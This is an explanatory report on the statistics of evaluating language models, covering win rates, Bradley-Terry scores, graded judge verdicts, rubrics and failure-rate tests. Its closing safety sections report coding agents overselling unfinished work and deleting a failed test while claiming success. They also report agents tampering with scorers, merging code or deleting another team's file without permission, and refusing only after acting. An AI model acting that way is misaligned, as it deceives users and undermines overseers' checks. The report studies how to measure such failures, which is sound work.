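Prompt selection needed fewer judgments than uniform sampling in 57% of trials on LMArena (standard error 7 percentage points), 57% on PPE (3 points) and 59% on UltraFeedback (4 points). Given its standard error, the LMArena result is compatible with no benefit. These percentages don't measure how many judgments the method saved.

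Choosing the prompts with the least certain verdicts was much worse, beating uniform sampling in only 12% to 38% of trials. Choosing the prompts on which the two models' answers shared the least wording did not help either, which suggests that differences in wording do not reliably predict whether people will prefer one answer.

To produce a full ranking, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs to compare. The method allows a higher risk of error on pairs that take more resources to resolve or are nearly tied. The table shows the results with quicksort. Agreement is the average share of verdicts consistent with the ranking, and a random order scores 50%.

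| Dataset | Models ranked | Share of judgments used | Agreement | Agreement of Bradley-Terry with all judgments | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 75.2% |

The loss of quality is small on UltraFeedback but larger on LMArena, where quicksort achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over a random order and Bradley-Terry achieved 92%. Most of the savings probably come from sorting and early stopping. Varying the accepted risk of error reduced the number of judgments by a further 27% to 41%. The main ranking results do not include a version with uniformly drawn prompts, so they do not isolate the contribution of prompt selection.

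Prompt selection is also a poor way to look for rare regressions, because a predictor trained on earlier verdicts is unlikely to pick the few prompts on which a new version unexpectedly fails.

### Precedents from StarCraft and chess

Developers of game-playing programs faced similar problems before developers of language models did. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of current and past agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two rules for choosing its opponents, both based on x, the learner's win rate against each opponent. Weighting opponents by (1 − x)^k, with k above zero, favors those that usually beat the learner, while weighting them by x(1 − x) favors those of similar strength. Under the second rule, an opponent that the learner beats half the time gets about 13 times the weight of one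 it beats 98% of the time.

The weight x(1 − x) is the same as the Fisher information, although AlphaStar used it to improve an agent rather than measure one. The league also contained "main exploiters", which, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), played only against the main agent and its past versions to find weaknesses in them. Evenly matched opponents alone might not have exposed those weaknesses.

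The rule is still in use. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a program that learned a card game through league play, calculates x from the last 50 recorded games against each opponent. It chooses 70% of its opponents by weight and the other 30% at random. No opponent's weight falls below 0.01, so the program still occasionally plays opponents it has always beaten. An evaluator could use a similar mixture to check whether a new model has become worse against old opponents.

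Chess-engine testers have the opposite problem, because the strongest engines draw most of their games from equal positions. When the two best engines play each other, no stronger opponent is available, so testers start games from unbalanced openings, which give one side an advantage. They play each opening twice so that each engine has the better side once.

Suppose the better of two engines wins 3% of games from equal positions, loses 2% and draws the rest. A tester would need about 3,900 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose the games start from an unbalanced opening, and the better engine wins 55% of its games with the favored side while its rival wins 45% of its games with that side, with all other games drawn. The tester would then need only about 780 games. But if the favored side always won, the engines would split every pair of games, and the tester would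 learn nothing about which was better.

When two leading language models both give excellent answers to easy prompts, harder prompts can also help distinguish them. These prompts must be hard enough to expose differences but not so hard that both models fail in the same way.

### Linking scores across baselines

To put scores against an old and a new baseline on one scale, the evaluator must measure the gap between the two baselines. Errors accumulate with each replacement. If an evaluator replaces the baseline five times, each time with a model 300 Elo points stronger, and measures each gap with 750 direct comparisons, the standard error is about 18 points for each gap and about 40 points for the total gap of 1,500. Comparing the first and last baselines directly would hardly help, because the newer one would almost never lose.

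Systematic errors are worse because they can add up along the chain. If each of the five links is 20 points too short, the chain will be 100 points too short, however many comparisons the evaluator makes. Errors of this size are plausible, given how far some of the direct results on the Xwin-LM page were from the predictions.

An evaluator can check the link between two baselines by running several models against both. Each model gives a separate estimate of the gap between the baselines, and if the estimates differ by more than sampling error, a single number cannot describe the change. The judge and prompts should stay the same during this check. Storing old models' answers lets the evaluator repeat the check after those models are no longer available.

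### Errors from adaptive schedules

Good adaptive pairing pushes every model's win rate toward 50%, which makes raw win rates almost meaningless. The evaluator must rely on fitted scores instead, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that biased sampling or a fragmented network of comparisons can make Bradley-Terry scores unreliable.

Corrections may not remove the problem of lopsided records. Daynauth and colleagues found that a weighted fit had a negligible effect. Elo, which updates ratings after each match, predicted held-out matches in the uneven Chatbot Arena data better than Bradley-Terry did, but Bradley-Terry preserved the order in 77% of consistent sets of three models, compared with 68% for Elo.

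Comparing only close neighbors also leaves the gap between the best and worst models uncertain. Suppose ten models are spaced 50 points apart, and the evaluator makes 500 comparisons between each pair of neighbors. The standard error of the gap between the best and worst models is 47 points, even after 4,500 comparisons. Another 500 comparisons directly between those two would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 30 points, despite an expected win rate of 93%. A few lopsided matches are therefore worth including if readers will compare models that are far apart.

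Early stopping can also produce perfect records. In the betting method with λ = 1 and no prompt selection, a model that wins its first eight comparisons reaches the threshold of 20. This happens about 10% of the time when its true win rate is 75%. The test correctly identifies the better model, but the observed win rate is 100%, and Bradley-Terry would assign an infinite lead if there were no other data. An evaluator who wants scores as well as a ranking needs to keep comparing the models after the winner is clear.

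### Cycles among close rivals

Xu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, non-transitive verdicts are most common between models of similar strength. Matching similar models therefore makes more of the comparisons prone to such verdicts, and a Swiss-style schedule may rank a model differently depending on which similar models it meets.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also found many cycles in their data, so no single order agreed with every majority preference. Some of these cycles are probably accidents of small samples. On PPE, every pair had fewer than 100 verdicts, and even with 100, a model that truly wins 52% of the time will appear weaker in about a third of samples. An evaluator should collect more votes on the pairs in a cycle before concluding that the preferences are inconsistent. If the cycle remains, reporting the models as tied, with their direct win rates,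 is more accurate than ranking them.

### A leader without a close rival

If one model is far ahead of all the others, no schedule can give it an equal opponent. Harder prompts may even widen the gap, as they did on Arena-Hard.

The evaluator could instead handicap the leader, for example by letting its opponent submit the best of several answers or work longer. To convert the result into a score, the evaluator would have to measure how much the handicap helps the opponent, and it might help some models more than others.

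The leader's previous version, or the same model at a lower effort setting, may also be similar in strength. However, related models probably make many of the same mistakes. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge has no reason to prefer either, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

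## Recording how much better an answer is

When no comparator of similar strength is available, an evaluator can still learn more from each comparison by asking the judge how much better the winning answer is. The judge then gives a graded verdict, usually on five levels from "much worse" to "much better".

Suppose a user asks for a Python script that deletes every image that is not horizontal from a folder and its subfolders. An old baseline's script skips the subfolders. Model X's script covers them but crashes on damaged files, so the judge calls it slightly better than the baseline's. Model Y's script covers the subfolders, handles damaged files, and lists the images before deleting them, so the judge calls it much better than the baseline's. A judge that only picks a winner would record a win for both models.

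Over ten prompts, the results might look like this:

| Model | Much better | Slightly better | Win rate | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 8 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 100% | 0.95 |

The average counts "much better" as 1 and "slightly better" as 0.5. The two win rates are identical, and Bradley-Terry would give both models an infinite lead over the baseline. If the models were equally good and answered separate samples of prompts, chance would produce a split this uneven in about 0.5% of tests.

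The grades also give a finite estimate of the gap between the two models. The odds of a "much better" verdict are 9 to 1 for Y and 1 to 4 for X. The ratio of these odds is 36, which corresponds to about 620 Elo points. With ten prompts, the margin of error is about 450 points either way.

### Fixed weights for each grade

The simplest way to use grades is to give each one a number and take the average. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this on 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline's and gives +1 for much better, +0.5 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for slightly worse and −1 for much worse. The final score averages the results against three baselines of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's smaller Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's older Llama 2 70B.

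Arena-Hard also has five levels of verdict, but Li and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry scores to them instead of averaging them. By default, a clear win or loss counts as three narrow ones. If a model has 490 wins and 10 narrow losses, its estimated lead is 676 Elo points when all the wins are narrow and 867 when all are clear. The extra weight does not add independent verdicts, so computing error bars still requires resampling whole prompts. An unbeaten model's estimated lead is infinite with or without the weights.

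An average of grades can distinguish between models that win every comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab stores Arena-Hard's verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Averaging two five-level verdicts, one for each order of the answers, would produce this scale. If a narrow win counts as 0.75, models that win every comparison can still score anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

The choice of weights can change a ranking. Suppose one model wins 80 of 100 comparisons narrowly and loses 20 narrowly. Another wins 50 clearly and 8 narrowly, and loses 42 narrowly. WildBench's scoring puts the second model ahead, with an average of 0.33 to 0.30. Arena-Hard's weights put the first ahead, with 80% of the weighted results to 79%. The first model also leads by ordinary win rate, 80% to 58%. None of these rankings is wrong, because they reflect different views of how many narrow losses a clear win should offset.

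### The judge's token probabilities

AlpacaEval 2.0 takes the margin from the judge's uncertainty. The judge outputs a single token naming the better answer, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the probabilities the judge assigned to the two possible tokens. If these are 0.72 for the tested model and 0.18 for the baseline, the tested model gets 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8, instead of a full win. The win rate is the average of these values over all prompts.

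Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts can make the win rate more precise. Suppose the judge prefers a model with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half. If it drew each verdict at random with these probabilities, the expected win rate would be 60% and the variance of a verdict would be 0.24. The probabilities have the same average but a variance of only 0.09, so the evaluator needs 62% fewer prompts for the same precision. The benefit disappears if the judge is nearly certain on every prompt, because its probabilities are then close to 0 or 1.

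A judge's confidence also doesn't measure how much better an answer is. If two answers are identical except for one typo, a judge may be almost certain which is better, although the difference is trivial. If one answer is far more accurate and the other far clearer, the judge may give each a 0.5 probability of being better.

The judge's confidence can also depend on an answer's length. When the AlpacaEval maintainers told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64%, and it fell to 23% when they told the model to be as concise as possible. A later length adjustment reduced this kind of effect by about two thirds. The maintainers also report that moving to single-token, continuous verdicts had unexpectedly lowered the judge's preference for long answers, so using probabilities probably did not cause the bias.

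### Ordinal versions of Bradley-Terry

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an evaluator can estimate from the data how far apart the grades are. Ordinal models do this by extending Bradley-Terry to more than two outcomes. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one for ties in 1967. With d as the gap between two models' scores and c as a threshold of zero or more, their model is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − c)))

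P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + c))

P(tie) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

The judge declares a winner only if one answer seems better by more than the threshold c. At c = 0, there are no ties and the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry. At c = 0.5, two equally strong models tie in 24% of comparisons.

Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970, in which P(tie) = ν√(P(win) × P(loss)) and the constant ν sets how common ties are. As in Bradley-Terry, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the gap between the scores.

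Both models predict that ties become rarer as the gap grows. Tang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in arena votes, where ties depended mainly on the prompt. A threshold that is higher for easy prompts might therefore fit the votes better than the same threshold for every prompt.

A five-level version needs a second threshold:

P(slightly better or much better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − c₁)))

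P(much better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − c₂)))

The formulas for "worse" are the same with −d in place of d. This table uses c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 3 and assumes that the evaluator knows both thresholds. The last two columns give the standard error of the lead with 500 comparisons.

| Gap d | Much better | Slightly better | Tie or worse | Standard error from wins, ties and losses (Elo points) | Standard error from five grades (Elo points) |
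|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 62% | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 18% | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 46 | 17 |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% | 122 | 37 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 331 | 95 |

When the models are evenly matched, the extra grades add almost no information. At a gap of 4, where the win rate is 98%, they make each comparison about seven times as informative, because the winner is easy to predict but the judge's choice between "slightly better" and "much better" is still hard to predict. Asking whether an answer is much better works like comparing the model with a baseline about 520 Elo points stronger.

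Grades would make it much easier to detect the broad regression considered earlier, which lowers a 98% win rate to 96.7%. In this model, the same regression lowers the share of "much better" verdicts from 73% to 62%, so the evaluator could detect it with about 290 prompts per version instead of 2,500.

The lower end of the scale is more useful for detecting a narrow regression. If the new version fails outright on 1.3% of prompts and the judge rates each failure much worse than the baseline's answer, the share of "much worse" verdicts rises from about 0.1% to 1.4%. Detecting this increase takes roughly 700 prompts per version. But if the baseline's answers are also bad on the prompts where the new version fails, the judge may rate the failures only slightly worse, or even better.

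These numbers describe an ideal judge that applies the same thresholds to every prompt. A real judge may rate an answer "much better" because of a small formatting difference on one prompt and only "slightly worse" because of a serious factual error on another.

### A simulation with real verdicts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used verdicts from actual judges to estimate how much grades help. They compared the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the size of each difference, with the sign test, which counts only how often each model did better.

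Suppose two models answer five prompts and the judge grades each answer against the same baseline on a scale from −2 to 2. Model A does one step worse than model B on three prompts and four steps better on two. The sign test counts three results for B and two for A. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences from smallest to largest. The three small differences share ranks 1 to 3, for a total of 6 in B's favor, and the two large ones share ranks 4 and 5, for a total of 9 in A's favor, so the evidence under this test leans toward A.

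For each of the 22 baselines, the other models form 210 pairs, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had 4,620 sets of real differences. They kept the 143 sets in which the better model's edge was about 5 percentage points. For a given number of prompts, they repeatedly picked one of these sets at random, drew that many differences from it and ran the Wilcoxon test. They looked for the smallest number of prompts at which the test detected the edge 80% of the time.

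Using the margins required 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test at the same average share of informative comparisons. This is a modest improvement of 213 fewer prompts, or about 19%.

The ordinal model predicts a small gain for well-matched comparisons. The simulation mixed good and poor baselines, so it does not show whether real grades help more when a win rate is saturated. The Wilcoxon test also makes stronger assumptions about the data than the sign test. For instance, it can mislead if one model has many small advantages and the other has a few large ones.

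### What judges respond to when answers are nearly equal

More grades are useful only if they reflect real differences in quality, which is least certain when two answers are nearly equal.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) examined judges' choices on five benchmarks with known correct answers, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. They had models answer without the multiple-choice options and asked a judge which of two answers was more likely to be correct. In almost 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness.

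The verdicts on answer pairs that were equally right or wrong still carried information about the models. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, rankings based on all answer pairs put an average of about 10% of model pairs in the opposite order from the accuracy ranking. Rankings based only on the equally right or wrong pairs reversed 16%. If the judge had been guessing, they would have reversed about half.

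Much of this information came from a flaw that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning tasks, they detected echo in 65% of answers, and it was more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

Remeli and Hardt tested whether echo caused the judge's preferences by adding it to one answer in each of 500 pairs, appending the question and answer three times. When both answers were equally correct, OpenAI's o3 preferred answer A 65% of the time before echo was added, 29% with echo added to A, and 81% with echo added to B. When only one answer was correct, adding echo had no clear effect.

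A judge's preference between equally correct answers can therefore be consistent and useful without measuring correctness. Echo helped identify weaker models in this group, but a developer could raise a model's score without making it more accurate by teaching it to stop after its answer. The study used plain verdicts, not grades, but if judges respond to the same cues when they grade, many "slightly better" verdicts will reflect those cues rather than correctness.

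Close verdicts are also the least repeatable, as Yorke's reruns showed, and Lin and colleagues treat them with caution in WildBench, changing a "slightly better" verdict to a tie if the preferred answer is more than 500 characters longer. A "much better" verdict stands whatever the length. But the rule had little effect on the rankings, whose correlation with Chatbot Arena's scores for 14 models was 0.973 without it and 0.976 with it.

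### Biases that comparison amplifies

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether comparing answers makes judges more susceptible to superficial qualities. They had the same judges either compare two answers directly or mark each one separately. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers and 319 deliberately misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions.

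The table shows how often each method agreed with the human choice:

| Judge | Misleading pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, marked separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, marked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 68% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 69% | 52% |

Scoring each answer separately worked better on the misleading pairs, but comparing the two answers worked better on the ordinary ones. On the misleading pairs, comparison was 16 points worse with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 2 points worse with GPT-4o, so the disadvantage may be small for current judges.

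Part of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from how Jeong and colleagues computed the marks. For the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible marks, weighted by the judge's token probabilities, which gives fine distinctions. For the ordinary pairs, they used the single mark the judge wrote, which made ties more likely.

When the judges chose the worse answer, they often still described its weaknesses accurately. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 explanations they read for incorrect comparisons. They therefore had the judge analyze each answer on its own before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%. An evaluator can store these analyses and reuse them when the same answer appears in another comparison.

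### Marks that bunch near the top

If comparing answers distorts a judge's preferences, an evaluator might have the judge mark each answer separately and subtract the marks to get the margin. Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that such margins are often falsely precise. In a public set of 480 answers, the judge GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of them exactly 0.85 out of 1 and 86% at least 0.85. GPT-5, the more trusted reference, gave only 48% at least 0.85. The two models' marks had a correlation of 0.39.

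Sood concludes that evaluators lose little by discarding the size of a difference when the judge measures it poorly. When GPT-4.1 nano gave two answers different marks, its ranking matched GPT-5's 74% of the time. That figure includes comparisons between answers to different prompts. Sood also compared a base model with three variants on the same prompts, but this test had only 49 pairs. The judge gave both answers the same mark in 23 pairs and ordered 22 of the other 26 correctly.

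Eighteen of those 22 correct results came from a variant designed to be unhelpful. Among the eight remaining pairs with different marks, the judge was right on four. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no reason to trust the judge's ordering of similar models. Sood also derived every comparison from the marks, so the study does not test marks against direct comparisons.

A better use of an unreliable margin is to calibrate it against trusted judgments. Sood fits a curve that converts the difference z between two marks into a probability of winning:

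P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.26z))

A difference of 0.05 between two answers' marks corresponds to a 55% chance that the reference judge prefers the higher-marked answer, and a difference of 0.3 to a 78% chance. The evaluator then averages these probabilities over all prompts to estimate the win rate.

The same idea works for graded verdicts. Suppose trusted graders check a sample and agree with 90% of "much better" verdicts but 60% of "slightly better" ones. If the evaluator counts each "much better" verdict as 0.9 of a win and each "slightly better" verdict as 0.6, model X from the first table has an estimated win rate of (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6) / 10, or 66%, and model Y has 87%, although the judge preferred each model's answer on every prompt. These rates may not hold for a new model whose mistakes are harder for the judge to see, so the sample should include answers from every model in the comparison.

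### Margins saturate too

Grades still saturate, but at a larger gap than win rates do. In the ordinal model, 99.3% of verdicts at a gap of 8 are "much better", and the standard error with 500 comparisons is 95 Elo points even with all five grades. When nearly every verdict is "much better", the evaluator has the same problem as with a 99% win rate. Token probabilities have the same limit, since their average barely changes when a judge is 99.99% sure instead of 99.9% sure.

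WildBench's results show compression well before that point. This table gives the difference between two models' average grades, multiplied by 100, against each baseline:

| Models compared | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | 21.9 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B | 9.4 | 17.8 | 24.0 |

The strong pair's scores are furthest apart against the strongest baseline, and the weak pair's against the weakest. GPT-4o averaged 59 out of a possible 100 against Llama 2, so higher scores were still possible. Saturation may not explain the whole pattern for the strong pair, because GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge and may have favored answers that resembled its own.

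The choice of baseline can still change the order of similar models. Llama 3 70B scored higher than Claude 3 Opus when the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2, but lower when it was Claude 3 Haiku.

Averaging three baselines did not make the ranking more accurate than using the best one alone. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.973 for the average of all three and 0.974 for Claude 3 Haiku, the baseline of medium strength.

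Adding grades such as "vastly better" would delay saturation further. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a seven-level scale might make more comparisons informative if the judge is good enough to use it. A judge that applies five levels inconsistently is unlikely to be more consistent with seven.

### Marks against a written rubric

An evaluator can avoid the baseline by marking each answer against written criteria, as WildBench does for a second score. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus helped write a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task, and Lin and colleagues reviewed the checklists by hand. For a request to write a poetic essay about the G20 summit, the questions include whether the essay has more than 1,200 words, uses factual and empirical data, and refers to ancient Indian history.

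The judge goes through the checklist, describes the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives a mark from 1 to 10. The marks have written definitions. A 5 or 6, for example, means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or missing information, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. Unlike a win, a 9 is supposed to mean that the answer solves the user's problem, whatever another model wrote.

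Removing the checklist lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena slightly, from 0.925 to 0.905. Marking a model's answers costs about $5 and takes about ten minutes, while graded comparisons with three baselines cost three to four times as much.

In return, the comparisons matched Chatbot Arena's scores more closely than the marks did, with correlations of 0.973 and 0.940 respectively across 14 models. Chatbot Arena's scores also come from comparisons, so this test may favor the comparison method. The marks were also bunched together, with GPT-4o, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all averaging between about 8.0 and 8.3 out of 10. The same models' graded scores against GPT-4 Turbo ranged from −20.4 to 1.5.

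Marking answers separately depends more on the judge's knowledge than comparing them does. Remeli and Hardt tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by asking judges either to compare two answers or to label each one correct or incorrect. The judge gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. Ranking models by its separate labels put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order, while ranking them by its comparisons put 20% in the wrong order. With o3, which answered 59% correctly, the two methods were about equally good. Across all five benchmarks, o3's separate labels did slightly better than its comparisons.

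The judges in that experiment had no rubric. A checklist with the correct answer, or the facts a good answer must contain, would give a weak judge some of the knowledge it lacks, so marking answers separately would probably be less of a disadvantage.

A rubric can also record a decline that comparisons with a weak baseline miss. Suppose the previous version's G20 essay satisfies all six items on a checklist, the new version's essay satisfies five because it leaves out the history, and the old baseline's satisfies two. A judge might call both newer essays much better than the baseline's, but the checklist records the omission.

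Rubric scores reach a ceiling when every answer satisfies every item. The evaluator can then write harder items without needing a stronger model to compare against. But scores from the old and new rubrics are not directly comparable, and neither are scores from different judges.

A checklist also measures only what its items cover. If the new version makes up a statistic and the judge does not check it, the essay may still satisfy all six items, and the made-up figure may even help it satisfy the item about empirical data.

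## Measuring safety failures directly

Safety evaluators can measure how often a model does one particular harmful thing, which is narrower than grading the quality of its answers with a rubric. The result is an absolute failure rate, the share of test cases in which the model shows a defined bad behavior, and it requires no comparison with another model. A claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" is only as sound as the tests behind it because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes, it means only that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

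### Defining and provoking a failure

The evaluator starts with a definition precise enough that two people reading the same transcript would usually agree on whether the failure occurred. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for coding agents that oversell their success, giving the user the impression that the work is more complete or better tested than it is. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. An agent that admits it skipped a test is not overselling, even if it got little done.

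Small changes in how a safety failure is defined can change the failure rate considerably. In December 2026, Arena published a ranking of how often AI agents comply with harmful requests. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. An evaluator who read only the final message would count these cases as refusals.

The next step is to write cases that give the model a reason to misbehave. Petrova and Burden assembled 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, each with written criteria for passing and failing. In one type, the model has criticized a startup's finances, and the user then mentions experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it gives in to the user's credentials without new evidence.

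A failure rate under this kind of pressure will usually be higher than the rate in everyday use. An evaluator can estimate the everyday rate by sampling ordinary sessions, as Zhang did with 8,600 coding sessions. About 2% contained severe overselling, and in about 2% the agent seriously undermined the checks on its work, for example by merging code without permission.

### What a clean record shows

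If a model's true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no failures in 300 cases is reassuring if failures are mild. But if users send a million similar requests a day, there could still be almost 10,000 failures a day.

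The bound assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are really 60 scenarios run five times each, with the same result every time, the bound is 4.9%.

Arena's ranking shows how similar repeated runs of the same request can be. Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. Other models judged the results. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If every run had independently had that chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once with 95% of the requests. It did so with only 68.3%, so its behavior depended heavily on the request.

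The number of attempts also affects the reported failure rate. On average, the 15 models complied with about 15% of requests per run, but they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five attempts. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the number of attempts.

### Comparing two versions

If each model is tested on a separate sample, about 340 cases per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.8% and 4.1% at the 5% significance level. An exact test, which is more reliable when failures are few, needs about 400 cases per model.

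Running both versions on the same cases is usually more efficient. Suppose the results on 1,000 cases are as follows:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 972 | 16 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 8 |

The failure rate has risen from 1.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%) to 2.4% (1.6% to 3.5%). The intervals overlap, but both versions were tested on the same cases, so the standard comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the 20 cases on which the versions differ. The new version failed 16 of these and the old version failed 4. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.2% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence of a regression. The evaluator can also read the 16 new failures to see whether they have a common cause.

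A test that finds no significant change does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one. Suppose failures rise from 2 to 5 in 200 cases, with four new failures and one fixed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.38, but the data are still consistent with a rise of up to 3.3 percentage points in the true failure rate (one-sided 95% limit).

The evaluator can address this by deciding in advance how much worsening is acceptable. The new version passes only if the upper limit for the increase is below that amount. Medical researchers call this a noninferiority test. If the versions are in fact equally safe, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

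n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where d is the share of cases on which the versions differ and m is the largest acceptable increase. If each version fails on 1% of cases and half of those failures are shared, d is 1%. The evaluator then needs about 2,500 cases for a limit of half a percentage point and about 620 for a limit of one point.

The right limit depends on the harm. An increase of half a point may be tolerable for excessive flattery but not for help with building weapons. Small permitted increases can also add up over many releases, so the evaluator should also set a ceiling on the absolute rate.

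### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of cheating. An agent may tamper with the scorer, achieve the goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

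These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent cases. If the other models' results are similarly precise, the fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors.

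A win rate would hide much of this difference. Suppose an evaluator compared each model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, using the idealized judge from the earlier example of an unsafe comparator. GPT-6.2 Astra would win 81.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 80.6%, although one cheats five times as often as the other. Detecting the difference from win rates would take about 64,000 comparisons per model, compared with 340 cases for a direct count.

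The tracker's overview does not say who or what decided whether a run counted as cheating, so the rates are hard to compare with those from other tests. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations but also sells private ones to AI developers. Faisal reports that the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Arena's Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which measures failures in real agent sessions. Its signals include unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena had already described a behavior similar to deceptive completion, which it called "bluffing", in which an agent presents incomplete work as finished when it could have disclosed that the work was incomplete.

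The announcement gives no failure rates and does not explain how Arena combines the signals. For Agent Arena, the ranking it launched in June, Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so that on average they face similar users and tasks. It then estimates each model's effect on a given signal:

effect = average result with this model − average result across all models

Random assignment is a considerable advantage over simply collecting transcripts. Zhang warns that comparisons between models in the coding study are unreliable because each model worked on a different, nonrandom set of sessions.

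Arena also has enough data to measure rare failures. In one week, users gave its agents 160,480 tasks. If these were divided equally among 40 models, each would have about 4,000 tasks, which is enough to estimate a 1% failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

If the Alignment Index uses the same formula, however, its scores are relative to the other models. Suppose a model fails in 2% of sessions when the average is 6%, which puts it 4 points ahead. If its rate later rises to 5% while the average rises to 10%, it will be 5 points ahead, so its score will improve even though it fails more than twice as often. Evaluators who want to detect regressions therefore need the underlying failure rates as well as the ranking.

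### Tests that models almost always pass

One could object that a test with a 98% pass rate is well suited to detecting regressions. Software engineers keep tests that have passed for years because a failure shows that something has broken.

The statistics support this argument when the pass rate is itself the quantity of interest. For a failure rate f, the Fisher information per case is

I(f) = 1 / [f(1 − f)]

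Each test case gives more information about a failure rate as failures become rarer, whereas each comparison gives less information about a Bradley-Terry gap as the win rate nears 0% or 100%. With 500 cases, the standard error of a failure rate is 0.6 percentage points at 2% and 2.2 points at 50%. Results near the end of the scale therefore make a model's strength harder to estimate but make a small increase in failures easier to notice.

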